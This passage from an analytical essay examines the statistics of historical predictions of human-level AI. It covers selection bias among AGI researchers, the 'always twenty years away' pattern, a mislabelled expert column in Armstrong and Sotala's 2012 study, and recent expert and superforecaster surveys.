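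The choice of searchers also affected which predictions were found. MIRI had created LessWrong, the site that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of 1990s futurists and was very active on Extropy Chat. MIRI's contractors could easily find forecasts from these communities. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set. While reading histories of AI for the 2016 study, Muehlhauser also found several qualifying forecasts that were missing from the dataset.

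### How much 65 related entries can tell us

Members of one mailing list read the same arguments and talk to each other, so their forecasts tend to converge. When they do, each additional forecast adds less information than a stranger's would. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ for a sample made up of clusters of *m* people, where ρ is the correlation between forecasts within a cluster. Dividing the number of entries by the design effect gives the number of independent entries that would carry about as much information about the average.

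If 65 entries fell into clusters of 15 with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, and the effective sample size would be 65 / 8, or about 8. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and the real groups differ in size, so the table shows the result for several values.

| Correlation within a cluster | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent entries |
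|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 15 | 4 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between entries removes more than half of the information. If individual dates have a standard deviation of 30 years, the average of 65 independent entries has a 95% margin of about seven years either way. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 21 years.

Collecting more forecasts from the same circles hardly helps. In the illustration, the equivalent number of independent entries can never reach nine, even if each cluster grows to a thousand people, because the newcomers' forecasts mostly repeat those already collected from their cluster. One forecaster with no connection to any of the clusters, given a suitable weight, would add more information than all the newcomers combined.

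The choice of predictors also affects significance tests. AI Impacts remarks that the six predictions from before 1980 all fall below the dataset's median of thirty years, and that this would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. That figure is one half to the sixth power, which assumes that the six predictions are independent. But most of these predictors were probably among the earliest AI scientists, who knew each other and shared much of their optimism. If the six predictions amount to three independent opinions, the probability is 12.5%, and the result is not very surprising.

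Dependence between predictions makes their average less certain, but doesn't make it systematically too early or too late. Even 65 forecasters who had never met could give dates that are too early if they had all started forecasting because they were hopeful about AI.

### Do optimists enter the field?

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers will be more optimistic than equally well-informed people picked at random. A person's view on when AI will arrive depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as a hopeful temperament or their reading of the history of technology. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to choose AI as a career, and AI researchers who think general intelligence is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. The argument depends on forecasts being matters of personal judgment. Temperament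 would matter less if researchers used an explicit procedure that others could check.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* observes that even unbiased forecasters, whose errors are as often early as late, will look optimistic as a group if only the most optimistic enter the field. Suppose that well-informed people expect AI in 2060 on average, and that their dates vary with personal optimism in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. If only the more optimistic half become AI researchers, the average researcher's date is about 2044, because the average of half a bell curve lies about 0.8 standard deviations, or 16 years, from the centre.

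In reality, careers also depend on things other than optimism, such as mathematical ability, money and who taught the introductory course. If optimism correlates at only 0.5 with whatever decides who enters the field, the same calculation gives a bias of eight years.

Selection can also happen twice. Suppose that the more optimistic half of the researchers in the first version then specialise in AGI. They make up the most optimistic quarter of the original population, and their predictions are on average about 25 years too early. The predictions of those who stay in other areas of AI are on average about six years too early. The two groups are 19 years apart, although everybody started with the same information. In the real data, AI Impacts found a gap of 18 years between the medians of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. The close match is an accident of the numbers chosen for the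 illustration, but selection alone could produce a gap of that size.

According to AI Impacts, selection into groups becomes a problem when the selected groups make most of the predictions. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000 and were the target of 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded. AI Impacts concludes that combined figures from statements and surveys are probably too early, by an amount on the order of decades.

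AI Impacts uses the gaps between groups' predictions as a rough upper limit on the bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It attributes most of each gap to bias in the smaller, selected group. In the illustration, half the population enters the field, so insiders are 16 years early on average and outsiders are 16 years late. If only the most optimistic tenth entered, they would be about 35 years early and the rest only four years late.

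The upper limit is uncertain because it assumes that the comparison group is not itself unusually optimistic. The outsiders in the dataset since 2000 are six people who were interested enough in AI to make a prediction about it, and there is no reason to think they represent the public. If every group in the dataset tends to predict AI too early, the differences between groups will understate their bias. The same concern applies to people who study AI forecasts without building AI. *Thoughts on short timelines* raises this concern about the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because people who expect AGI soon are much more likely to spend years thinking and talking about it.

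### Or do insiders know more?

AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they can see progress that has not yet reached others. AI Impacts concedes that this explanation is hard to rule out. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, adds that they may be subject to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. We should give the researchers' dates more weight than other people's if they reflect knowledge, but discount them if they reflect selection or the planning fallacy. Grace finds it hard to believe that selection plays no part.

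The shapes of the groups' cumulative curves might have distinguished these explanations. Under the planning fallacy, Grace suggests, AGI researchers' waiting times might all be a fixed fraction, such as half, of other AI researchers' waiting times. Under selection, the AGI curve would resemble the early part of the AI curve, with the pessimists removed. With real expertise, there might be dates that no well-informed person predicts, or the forecasts might fall in a narrower range. Grace concluded that these explanations all produce similar graphs and roughly fit the data. With only 13 AGI researchers, each person moves the curve by almost eight percentage points, so small differences in shape are very weak evidence.

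Following people over time would give better evidence. Someone could ask students when they expect human-level AI before they choose a specialty, and ask them again after several years of work. If selection explains the gap, future AGI researchers will already give earlier dates than their classmates as students. If knowledge explains it, their dates will start out similar to their classmates' and become earlier as they learn more. The historical datasets can't be used this way because they usually record a person's prediction only once, after that person has settled in a field.

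Large modern surveys don't solve the problem either. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They compared the people who answered with the people they had invited, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is a great improvement on a collection of public statements, for which nobody has a list of those who stayed silent. But this comparison tests whether optimistic researchers are more likely to answer, not whether optimistic people are more likely to become researchers.

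Another test is whether insiders and outsiders still disagree after sharing information. If insiders have seen something that others have not, they should be able to describe it, and well-informed outsiders should then move towards the insiders' dates. If the outsiders understand the evidence and keep their later dates, temperament becomes the more likely explanation.

Forecasts about the near future offer a more direct check because they can soon be tested. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. They had no particular expertise in AI, and their forecasts of how fast the computing power used for training would grow have already proved wrong. This supports the view that outsiders give late dates because they know less. In 2023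 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had engaged much more deeply with AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. They may have learned something from studying AI, or they may have studied it because they already took early AI seriously, so their forecast does not settle the original question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two groups' answers to the same questions. The median year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts gave a slightly later date, whereas either selection or inside knowledge would lead us to expect an earlier one. However, they included economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so they are not the kind of insiders that AI Impacts had in mind.

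The panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May 2026, shortly before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the public's median was already too low with more than seven months of the year left. The expert and superforecaster medians differed by only six minutes, so this question can't show which group understood AI better. A long series of such questions could, if the organisers scored AGI researchers, other AI researchers and outsiders separately.

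## Is human-level AI always predicted to be about twenty years away?

People often complain that AI is always predicted to be twenty years away, and the original dataset gives this some support. Of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala analyzed, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. According to Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions*, the numbers taper off gradually beyond 25 years, with a slight rise at fifty, and twelve predictions are for more than 75 years ahead. Excluding those twelve, half of the predictions fall between 15 and 30 years.

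Almost two thirds of the predictions lie outside the peak, so "always" is still too strong. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and took this as strong evidence that experts do not predict AI well.

They also discussed a common explanation for the peak, that predicting such a date protects the forecaster's reputation. A person who says AI is about twenty years away gets credit for working on something important, and nobody can prove them wrong during their current career. In Armstrong's post, the date is 20 to 30 years ahead, by which time the forecaster has retired. One reader replied that forecasters only need to wait until everyone has forgotten the prediction, not until they retire, because people so rarely check.

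A twenty-year prediction would protect a forecaster of fifty, who will probably have retired by then, much better than one of thirty, who will still be working. If forecasters chose dates to fall after their retirement, young ones should look further ahead than old ones, but AI Impacts found practically no correlation between age and predicted time to AI. The version of the explanation that concerns readers doesn't depend on age, but it is hard to distinguish from a sincere belief that AI is twenty years away. In its review of possible biases, AI Impacts found weak evidence that predictions cluster around twenty years and little evidence that a bias is responsible.

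### How much of the peak could be chance?

To judge whether 34 is surprisingly high, we need to estimate how many predictions would fall in the same ten years if forecasters had no special preference for them. Waiting times can't be negative and a few are very long, so a reasonable model is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the waiting times follow a bell curve. If the median is 25 years and 12 of the 95 predictions lie beyond 75 years, as in the real data, about 20% of predictions, or 19, fall between 15 and 25 years. Using a median of 22 or 30 years changes this share by less than two percentage points. The real peak contains about 15 more predictions than we would expect from a smooth curve.

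If the 95 predictions were independent, an excess this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. But some people appear in the original list more than once. If I. J. Good's 1965 statement is read as a range, his predictions of 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970 put AI 21, 16, 17 and 24 years ahead, so one person's opinion could add four entries to the peak.

Forecasters who influence each other have a similar effect. Suppose they fall into clusters of fifteen, as in the earlier illustration of the design effect. With a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the 95 predictions carry as much information as about 40 independent ones. The peak is then about 2.5 standard errors above the smooth curve, which would still be unusual. (A standard error is the typical size of a chance error.) With a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about twelve, and the peak is less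 than 1.5 standard errors above the curve, which would not be surprising. Since nobody has measured the correlation, we can't say how unlikely the peak is.

### Round numbers

Hardly anyone says that AI is 17 or 32 years away. Suppose every forecaster rounds their real estimate to 10, 20, 50 or 100 years, whichever is closest in ratio. Then everyone with an estimate between about 14 and 32 years says "twenty". Under the smooth curve, 32% of forecasters, or 30 out of 95, fall in that range, so rounding alone could produce nearly the whole peak.

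However, rounding on that scale would also put about 25 predictions at exactly fifty years, where Armstrong saw only a slight increase. One reader thought even that increase could be random variation. If only a quarter of forecasters round this way, they add about six predictions at fifty years and raise the expected number in the peak from 19 to 22. Rounding therefore probably explains only a few of the fifteen extra predictions.

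Round calendar years may matter more than a distance of twenty years. Anyone who predicted 2030 at any time from 2005 to 2014 was looking 16 to 25 years ahead, and 2030 is the median of Armstrong's dates. Another reader of the post connected predictions of the same date with diagonal lines on Armstrong's scatter plot and saw four or five clusters, including one around 2000, a large one in the 2020s and 2030s, and four predictions of 2200. A third reader warned that clusters found in so few points are unlikely to reappear in new data, which is a fair objection to the exact groups. But if forecasters in the 2000s were attracted to a date such as 2030, they would produce the same peak as forecasters attracted to a distance of twenty years.

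### Choosing the interval after seeing the data

The stereotype in Armstrong's post is that people predict new technologies 20 to 30 years ahead. Armstrong suggested the 15–25 year range only after looking at the histogram, writing that the data did not quite support the stereotype but would support that range. In the paper, however, Armstrong and Sotala present 15 to 25 years as the popular belief they are testing, and report that they found evidence for it.

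This makes the result look stronger than it is, because a researcher who can move the interval will usually find one that fits. A simple correction is to multiply the probability of a chance result by the number of intervals the researcher would have accepted. With ten possible intervals and independent predictions, the corrected probability would still be below 1%. The choice of interval therefore weakens the result but does not explain the peak by itself. The result also depends on how independent the forecasters were.

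A reader commented that the differences between experts and amateurs were well within the range of random variation. Armstrong agreed, and explained that there was no formal test because, with so little data and so many potential biases, one "would only give us a spurious feeling of certainty". The same reasoning applies to the peak, and is a good reason not to trust a very small p-value. But a test can also show that chance could easily have produced a pattern, which readers may not realise from a histogram alone.

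The peak is less impressive in the edited dataset. In 2016 Armstrong replotted AI Impacts' version for *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and reported that 36% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead and 22% were more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong thought all but one of the groups of forecasters still clearly preferred the 10 to 25 year range. But this interval is fifteen years long and contains the same share of predictions as a ten-year interval did in the original data.

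We can again compare this with a smooth curve, based on AI Impacts' median of 30 years and the 22% of predictions beyond 75 years. The curve puts 26% of predictions between 10 and 25 years, or about 15 out of 58, while Armstrong's percentages are consistent with 21. Even if all the forecasters were independent, a count this high would occur by chance about 6% of the time, before allowing for the choice of interval. Part of the change probably comes from the different coding of "within" statements.

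### Predictions before and after 2000

"Always twenty years away" also implies that forecasters in 1960 and in 2010 looked equally far ahead. Armstrong thought the predictions were remarkably consistent in this respect, except for the very long ones, which first appeared in the 1990s.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* tested this with the edited dataset. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted time to AI, and a pair of cumulative curves, one for predictions made before 2000 and one for those made since. The curves were never more than about 15 percentage points apart, and AI Impacts calculated that a gap of this size was fairly likely to occur by chance.

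The samples are too small to reveal even a large change in forecasters' behaviour, so these results don't show that it stayed the same. AI Impacts' breakdown by group lists 18 forecasters before 2000 and 41 since. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two cumulative curves by their largest gap, and with groups of this size that gap would have to be about 38 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

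The correlation is no more precise. With 59 predictions, a measured value of 0.13 is compatible with anything from about −0.13 to 0.37. Extreme predictions also affect it heavily, and a single one, such as the prediction of 3012, could produce much of a correlation this small. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the predictions, would avoid this sensitivity to extremes.

The dates of the predictions are a further weakness. AI Impacts notes that most were made within twenty years of one another, so their similarity is not surprising. Even the pre-2000 group is fairly recent. Only six of its predictions are from before 1980, and about half are from the 1990s, when many of the futurists who made later predictions were already active.

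The best evidence that predictions have changed over time is that the six oldest are all below the median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is 1.6%, but that figure assumes six independent forecasters. Michie's 1972 survey is evidence against such a change. AI Impacts compared it with ten surveys made since 2005, and its median of fifty years was the third longest of the eleven. That median is imprecise because Michie offered no option between 20 and 50 years, but the survey had about ten times as many respondents as there are early public statements. It is therefore doubtful that computer scientists of the time were generally more optimistic than later ones.

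### Does a receding date show bias?

If forecasters always predict that human-level AI is the same number of years away, the date they predict must keep moving later. In AI Impacts' data, the median predicted date was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for predictions made since. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) estimated from a chart of individual predictions and surveys together that the median had moved later by about one year per year.

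Armstrong thought this consistency was a bad sign. Earlier forecasters had been wrong, and he thought it extraordinarily unlikely that well-informed modern forecasters would arrive at the same distribution of waiting times. AI Impacts agrees that similar forecasts in different decades are some evidence that forecasters ignore what has changed in the meantime. But it considers this evidence weaker than it seems, because a reasonable person's expectations can also look the same after time has passed.

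Even a perfect forecaster could keep predicting that AI is about twenty years away. Suppose that AI has a 3% chance of arriving in each year in which it does not yet exist, and that the forecaster knows this. The chance that AI still does not exist after *t* years is 0.97<sup>*t*</sup>. This is 51% after 22 years and just under 50% after 23, so the median forecast is 23 years. If AI has not arrived twenty years later, the chance is still 3% a year and the median is still 23 years away. The forecaster would give median dates of 1983 in 1960, 2003 in 1980 and 2023 in 2000, without making a mistake. Under these assumptions, there is a 16% chance that AI takes more than sixty years to arrive, so a long series of receding dates would not be very unusual.

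The same arithmetic makes the wide disagreement between forecasters look less dramatic. A forecaster who thinks the yearly chance is 1% gives a median of 69 years, while one who thinks it is 3% gives a median of 23 years. Both yearly chances are small, and nobody has a good way to choose between them.

The example unrealistically assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly chance. A real forecaster has to guess it, and each year without AI is a reason to think the guess was too high. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Muehlhauser wrote the 2015 study, has a method for calculating how fast the guess should fall. The forecaster starts with a "first-trial probability", the chance of success in the first year of trying. The more "virtual successes" the forecaster assumes, the firmer this initial opinion is and the more slowly the forecaster moves away from it.

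With one virtual success and a first-trial probability *p*, the chance of AI in the next year, after *n* years of failure, is 1 / (1/*p* + *n*). The median wait is 1/*p* − 1 + *n* years, so each year without AI lengthens the wait by one year and makes the predicted date two years later. The table compares three forecasters who all begin with a median wait of 23 years.

| Years without AI | Certain of a constant 3% | Ten virtual successes | One virtual success |
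|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| 20 | 23 years | 24 years | 43 years |
| 60 | 23 years | 27 years | 83 years |

Someone with a weak initial opinion should therefore have expected a much longer wait in 2015 than in 1956, unless they had seen enough progress to make up for the delay, while someone with a firm opinion should hardly have changed their estimate of the wait. Forecasters rarely explained how sure they were of their assumptions, so a predicted wait that stays at twenty or thirty years could come from a firm opinion, real progress or a failure to learn.

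The predicted wait for nuclear fusion, the usual comparison for AI, may have grown over time, as learning from failure would require. This differs from the old joke that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022), who had spent sixty years in the field, recalled that a reactor was predicted to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and thirty when they were thirty. Laplace's rule, a version of the method above with a first-trial probability of 50%, would give almost the same forecasts, since its median wait after *n* years of failure is *n* + 1 years. However, Open Philanthropy considers 50% far too high a starting point for AI, and Turchi was recalling briefings rather than analysing a dataset.

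Muehlhauser suggests a simpler explanation for the AI forecasts. When people have no idea how long a technology will take, less than 10 years may feel too soon because nobody can see a clear path to it. More than 50 years may feel overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind. In every decade, they would then choose something in between, even if they had no wish to protect their reputations. Muehlhauser proposed to test this by collecting old forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers. If people also predicted that those were 10 to 50 years away, regardless of how close they were, the range would reflect forecasters' habits and contain little information about AI.

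### Has the pattern lasted?

Forecasts since 2020 have not stayed at twenty years. In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was that AGI was fifty years away. By February 2026, the median date was 2033, seven years away, according to 80,000 Hours. It also found that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. Someone who always says "twenty years", or who is certain that the chance of AGI arriving is a constant 3% a year, would not have changed their estimate this way.

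Survey predictions have moved less, and their dates have been more stable than their waiting times. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 post with a table of earlier surveys, gives a median of 2040 for a survey at a 2009 AGI conference, a wait of 31 years, and 2050 for a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a wait of 39 years. Grace observed in 2015 that recent surveys fairly reliably put AI between 2040 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 medians, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are still in that range. If the wait had stayed at the 2009 survey's 31 years, the median would have been 2057 by 2026.

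The waits in the 2026 survey are 24 and 21 years, both back within Armstrong and Sotala's range. Alongside the earlier surveys, these results look more like predicted dates in the 2040s that stayed roughly the same as time passed than new evidence that human-level AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. However, the surveys asked different people about somewhat different machines, and the dates did not always stay the same. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was thirteen years earlier than in the same organisers' 2022 survey.

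People who think about AI timelines professionally often give earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical participant in one forecasting survey as a junior AI professional who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2040, about fifteen years ahead. These professionals were probably more interested in AI than most people to begin with, so we can't infer from their dates how far general opinion has moved.

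Repeated forecasts from the same person are more informative, because the sample does not change. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked well-known forecasters and found that most moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several moved them later between 2025 and 2026, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Everyone in the comparison who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

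## Did experts predict differently from non-experts?

Armstrong and Sotala reported that similar shares of expert and non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. They labelled 62 of the 95 predictions "expert" and the other 33 "non-expert". In that range were 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also drew a histogram of the time to AI for each group and called the two graphs "almost identical".

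Armstrong and Sotala defined experts as people with expertise in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development, and non-experts as journalists, writers and amateurs. They divided the predictions this way because they expected experts to do better. When they saw no difference, they concluded that there was no sign that experts had "brought any added value" to AI timelines.

The conclusion was easy to believe because it agreed with psychological research reviewed earlier in the paper. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and much worse when they get no feedback. Hardly anybody who predicts human-level AI gets this kind of feedback.

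Armstrong noted two small differences in *AI timeline predictions*. The amateurs' graph lacked the slight rise at fifty years, and amateurs were more likely to put AI over 75 years away. Non-experts also made four of the seven predictions for dates after 2100. Such dates made up 12% of non-experts' predictions and 5% of experts'. Armstrong still concluded that there was very little difference between the groups.

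### The missing column

In May 2016 Grace pointed out that the public spreadsheet does not record who is an expert, so nobody could have used it to make this comparison. The closest thing it has is the "expert authority" code, which Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read as a list of experts. As far as Grace could tell, the code covers both experts who state an intuition without justifying it and non-experts who base their prediction on what experts think.

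The numbers match exactly. The code applies to 62 of the 95 predictions and not to the other 33, and no other column could plausibly have identified the experts. Sotala said this must have been what happened, and both men agreed that the finding rested on an error. About a year earlier, in June 2015, the AI Impacts page *Accuracy of AI Predictions* had described the finding as "in doubt" because of errors in the analysis.

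The mistake is obvious for Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, who each have at least one prediction with the code and at least one without it. Armstrong and Sotala were therefore partly comparing these five people with themselves. But the five people's entries make up only a little over a tenth of the data, so they do not fully explain why the groups look similar.

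Grace listed other people who seemed to be in the wrong group. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, counted as non-experts. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, presumably because his article relied on what Minsky had told him.

One side of the comparison actually consisted of experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who deferred to experts. The other side consisted of most of the non-experts, experts who gave a model or an argument, and some entries whose basis was unclear. Grace called this division "pretty random", and it seems unlikely to help answer any question about expertise.

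If a fraction *a* of the people classified as experts are really non-experts, and a fraction *b* of those classified as non-experts are really experts, the measured difference between the groups' average predictions is 1 − *a* − *b* times the true difference. This assumes that the misclassified people are typical of the group they really belong to.

Grace noticed about ten obviously dubious labels but did not check everyone's expertise. If five were on each side, *a* would be 5/62 and *b* would be 5/33, and a true difference of 30 percentage points would appear as 23. If *a* were also 5/62 but fifteen of the 33 supposed non-experts were experts who had given reasons, the same difference would appear as only 14. Ten errors would leave most of a large difference visible, but we would need a complete list of experts to know how many errors there were.

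### Too few predictions to show that the groups were the same

Even with perfect labels, Armstrong and Sotala could not have shown that experts and non-experts predict alike. The expert share in the 16 to 25 year range is 33.9% and the non-expert share is 39.4%, a difference of −5.5 points. The standard error of a difference between two shares is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 62 and 33 predictions, it comes to 10.4 points.

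The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from roughly −26 to +15 points. The data are compatible with experts being much less likely than non-experts to choose this range, or noticeably more likely. Armstrong and Sotala saw no clear difference, but differences large enough to matter could easily have existed.

To show that experts and non-experts predict alike, a study has to set beforehand the largest difference that would still count as alike, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If that limit were 10 percentage points, the study would need about 400 independent predictions with the same two-to-one mix of experts and non-experts, even if the two shares turned out to be identical. The original dataset has 95 predictions, and several people in it appear more than once.

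Agreement over a single ten-year range is also weak evidence that the rest of the distributions match. Two groups could each place 35% of their predictions in that range, with one group placing the rest earlier and the other placing the rest later. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares entire distributions, would detect a difference at the 5% level only if the two cumulative curves were about 29 percentage points apart somewhere. Random variation could therefore explain the similarities as easily as the small differences that Armstrong noticed.

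### The predictions regrouped by occupation

Grace thought redoing the analysis with correct labels would be straightforward, and delayed the correction in the hope of doing so. Grace eventually published the correction without a new analysis, to stop people relying on the false result. The best substitute for that analysis is AI Impacts' grouping of the edited dataset. The editors sorted predictors by their apparent research areas and activities, and calculated the median minPY for each group.

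| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers tended to predict AI earlier than other AI researchers did. For almost any date this century, the share who had predicted AI by then is at least 20 percentage points higher among AGI researchers. In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts ordered each group from most to least optimistic and compared members at matching positions. The gap grew from about five years between the most optimistic members to at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

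The medians also suggest that "non-expert" was not a useful category. Futurists and others are both non-experts in AI research, but the futurists have the earliest median in the table, 2030, and the others have the latest, 2101, about seventy years later. If we pooled these two groups, their median would lie somewhere between those dates. The median for all the AI researchers, including those working on AGI, would lie between 2033 and 2051, so the two pooled medians could easily be close together.

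But each median is very uncertain. If six forecasters come independently from a larger population, there is a 3% chance that all six predictions fall on the same side of the population's true median. A 95% interval for that median therefore has to span all six predictions. For thirteen AGI researchers, it runs from the third-earliest prediction to the third-latest. AI Impacts calls the figures for the two small groups fairly noisy. On its page, it uses 2062 rather than 2101 as the median for "other" predictors when it compares them with surveys.

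Calendar dates can also mislead when groups made their predictions at different times. Among predictions made before 2000, the median date was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. AI Impacts attributes this 43-year gap at least partly to timing, because the AI researchers' predictions were concentrated in the early decades. It did not check whether, since 2000, AGI researchers had also made their predictions earlier than other AI researchers. If they had, part of the 18-year gap between those groups would have the same cause.

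Waiting times avoid this problem. Armstrong used them for his 2016 chart in Grace's post, and gave the share of each group's predictions in each of two ranges. The last column of the table below shows the group sizes that fit his percentages. These sizes are larger than in the previous table for every group except AGI researchers, which suggests that he included predictions from before 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Group size that fits |
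|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought it showed a few patterns. AGI researchers were optimistic and fairly similar to futurists, while the others were pessimistic. He had earlier thought that no group stood out.

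AGI researchers were 27 percentage points more likely than other AI researchers to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +59 points. The evidence for a difference in long-range predictions is a little stronger. One of the thirteen predictions by AGI researchers was for more than 75 years ahead, compared with four of the eight by other AI researchers. If the two groups were equally likely to make such predictions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. However, this is the most striking contrast among the six possible pairs of groups.

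It is therefore reasonable to think the groups differed, especially since AGI researchers give earlier dates by both measures. But if the samples were too small to support the 2012 result, they are also too small for the corrected grouping to prove the opposite.

### How long the claim lasted

The original finding continued to circulate in a 2015 book, which reprinted Armstrong and Sotala's paper with an abstract saying that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". Readers of the book have no reason to look for Grace's correction, which appeared a year later in a blog post about a spreadsheet.

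Sarma and colleagues still presented the claim as a finding in their 2026 report for RAND, and cited the reprint. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting, while people directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. We can't tell from this whether a model or a person introduced the claim, but the people checking facts missed an error that had been corrected ten years earlier. A policymaker who read the report would have been misinformed about whether to listen to experts.

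Sarma and colleagues give another reason for caution about experts that does not depend on the faulty comparison. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This disagreement would be a problem even if experts' predictions differed sharply from laypeople's.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, takes a more careful position. It says that these researchers have no known unusual skill at forecasting, but that their knowledge of the field puts them in a good position to make informed guesses. It leaves open how good those guesses are, and the 2012 data could not have supported a much stronger conclusion.

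### Comparisons with properly defined groups

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by deciding who counts as an expert before they collect forecasts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes an early survey of this kind, in which experts in AI and robotics and a separate group of non-experts estimated when a computer might be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

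The survey's design also reflects a concern about which experts to ask. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, only 29 of the 170 respondents were on a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The 2017 paper conjectured that experts who did not work on AGI would be more cautious. AI Impacts had found this difference in the edited dataset.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger comparison, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Each month, the institute surveys 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. On most questions, the experts expect faster progress than the public does.

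| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Chance that AI will be at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution | 32% | 22% |

Careless answers could explain why the public expects less progress than the experts. To check, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other, so low effort or poor understanding probably does not explain the gap.

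For the first two questions in the table, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, but the predictions of experts and the public still overlap. Murphy and colleagues report that a randomly chosen expert expects faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public 16% more often than chance would predict. Chance would predict 50%, so if the 16% is a relative increase, the expert expects faster progress about 58% of the time and the member of the public does the other 42%.

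Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison could easily have shown no visible difference even if experts and non-experts differed by about as much as they do in the panel. With samples of 62 experts and 33 non-experts, a standard test that ranks all the forecasts would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time, even if every label were correct and every forecast independent.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the predictions of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, and these differences were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

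Experts disagreed far more among themselves. A quarter of them gave a probability above 81% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compare five groups in their final sample: 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can do week-long freelance programming jobs. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

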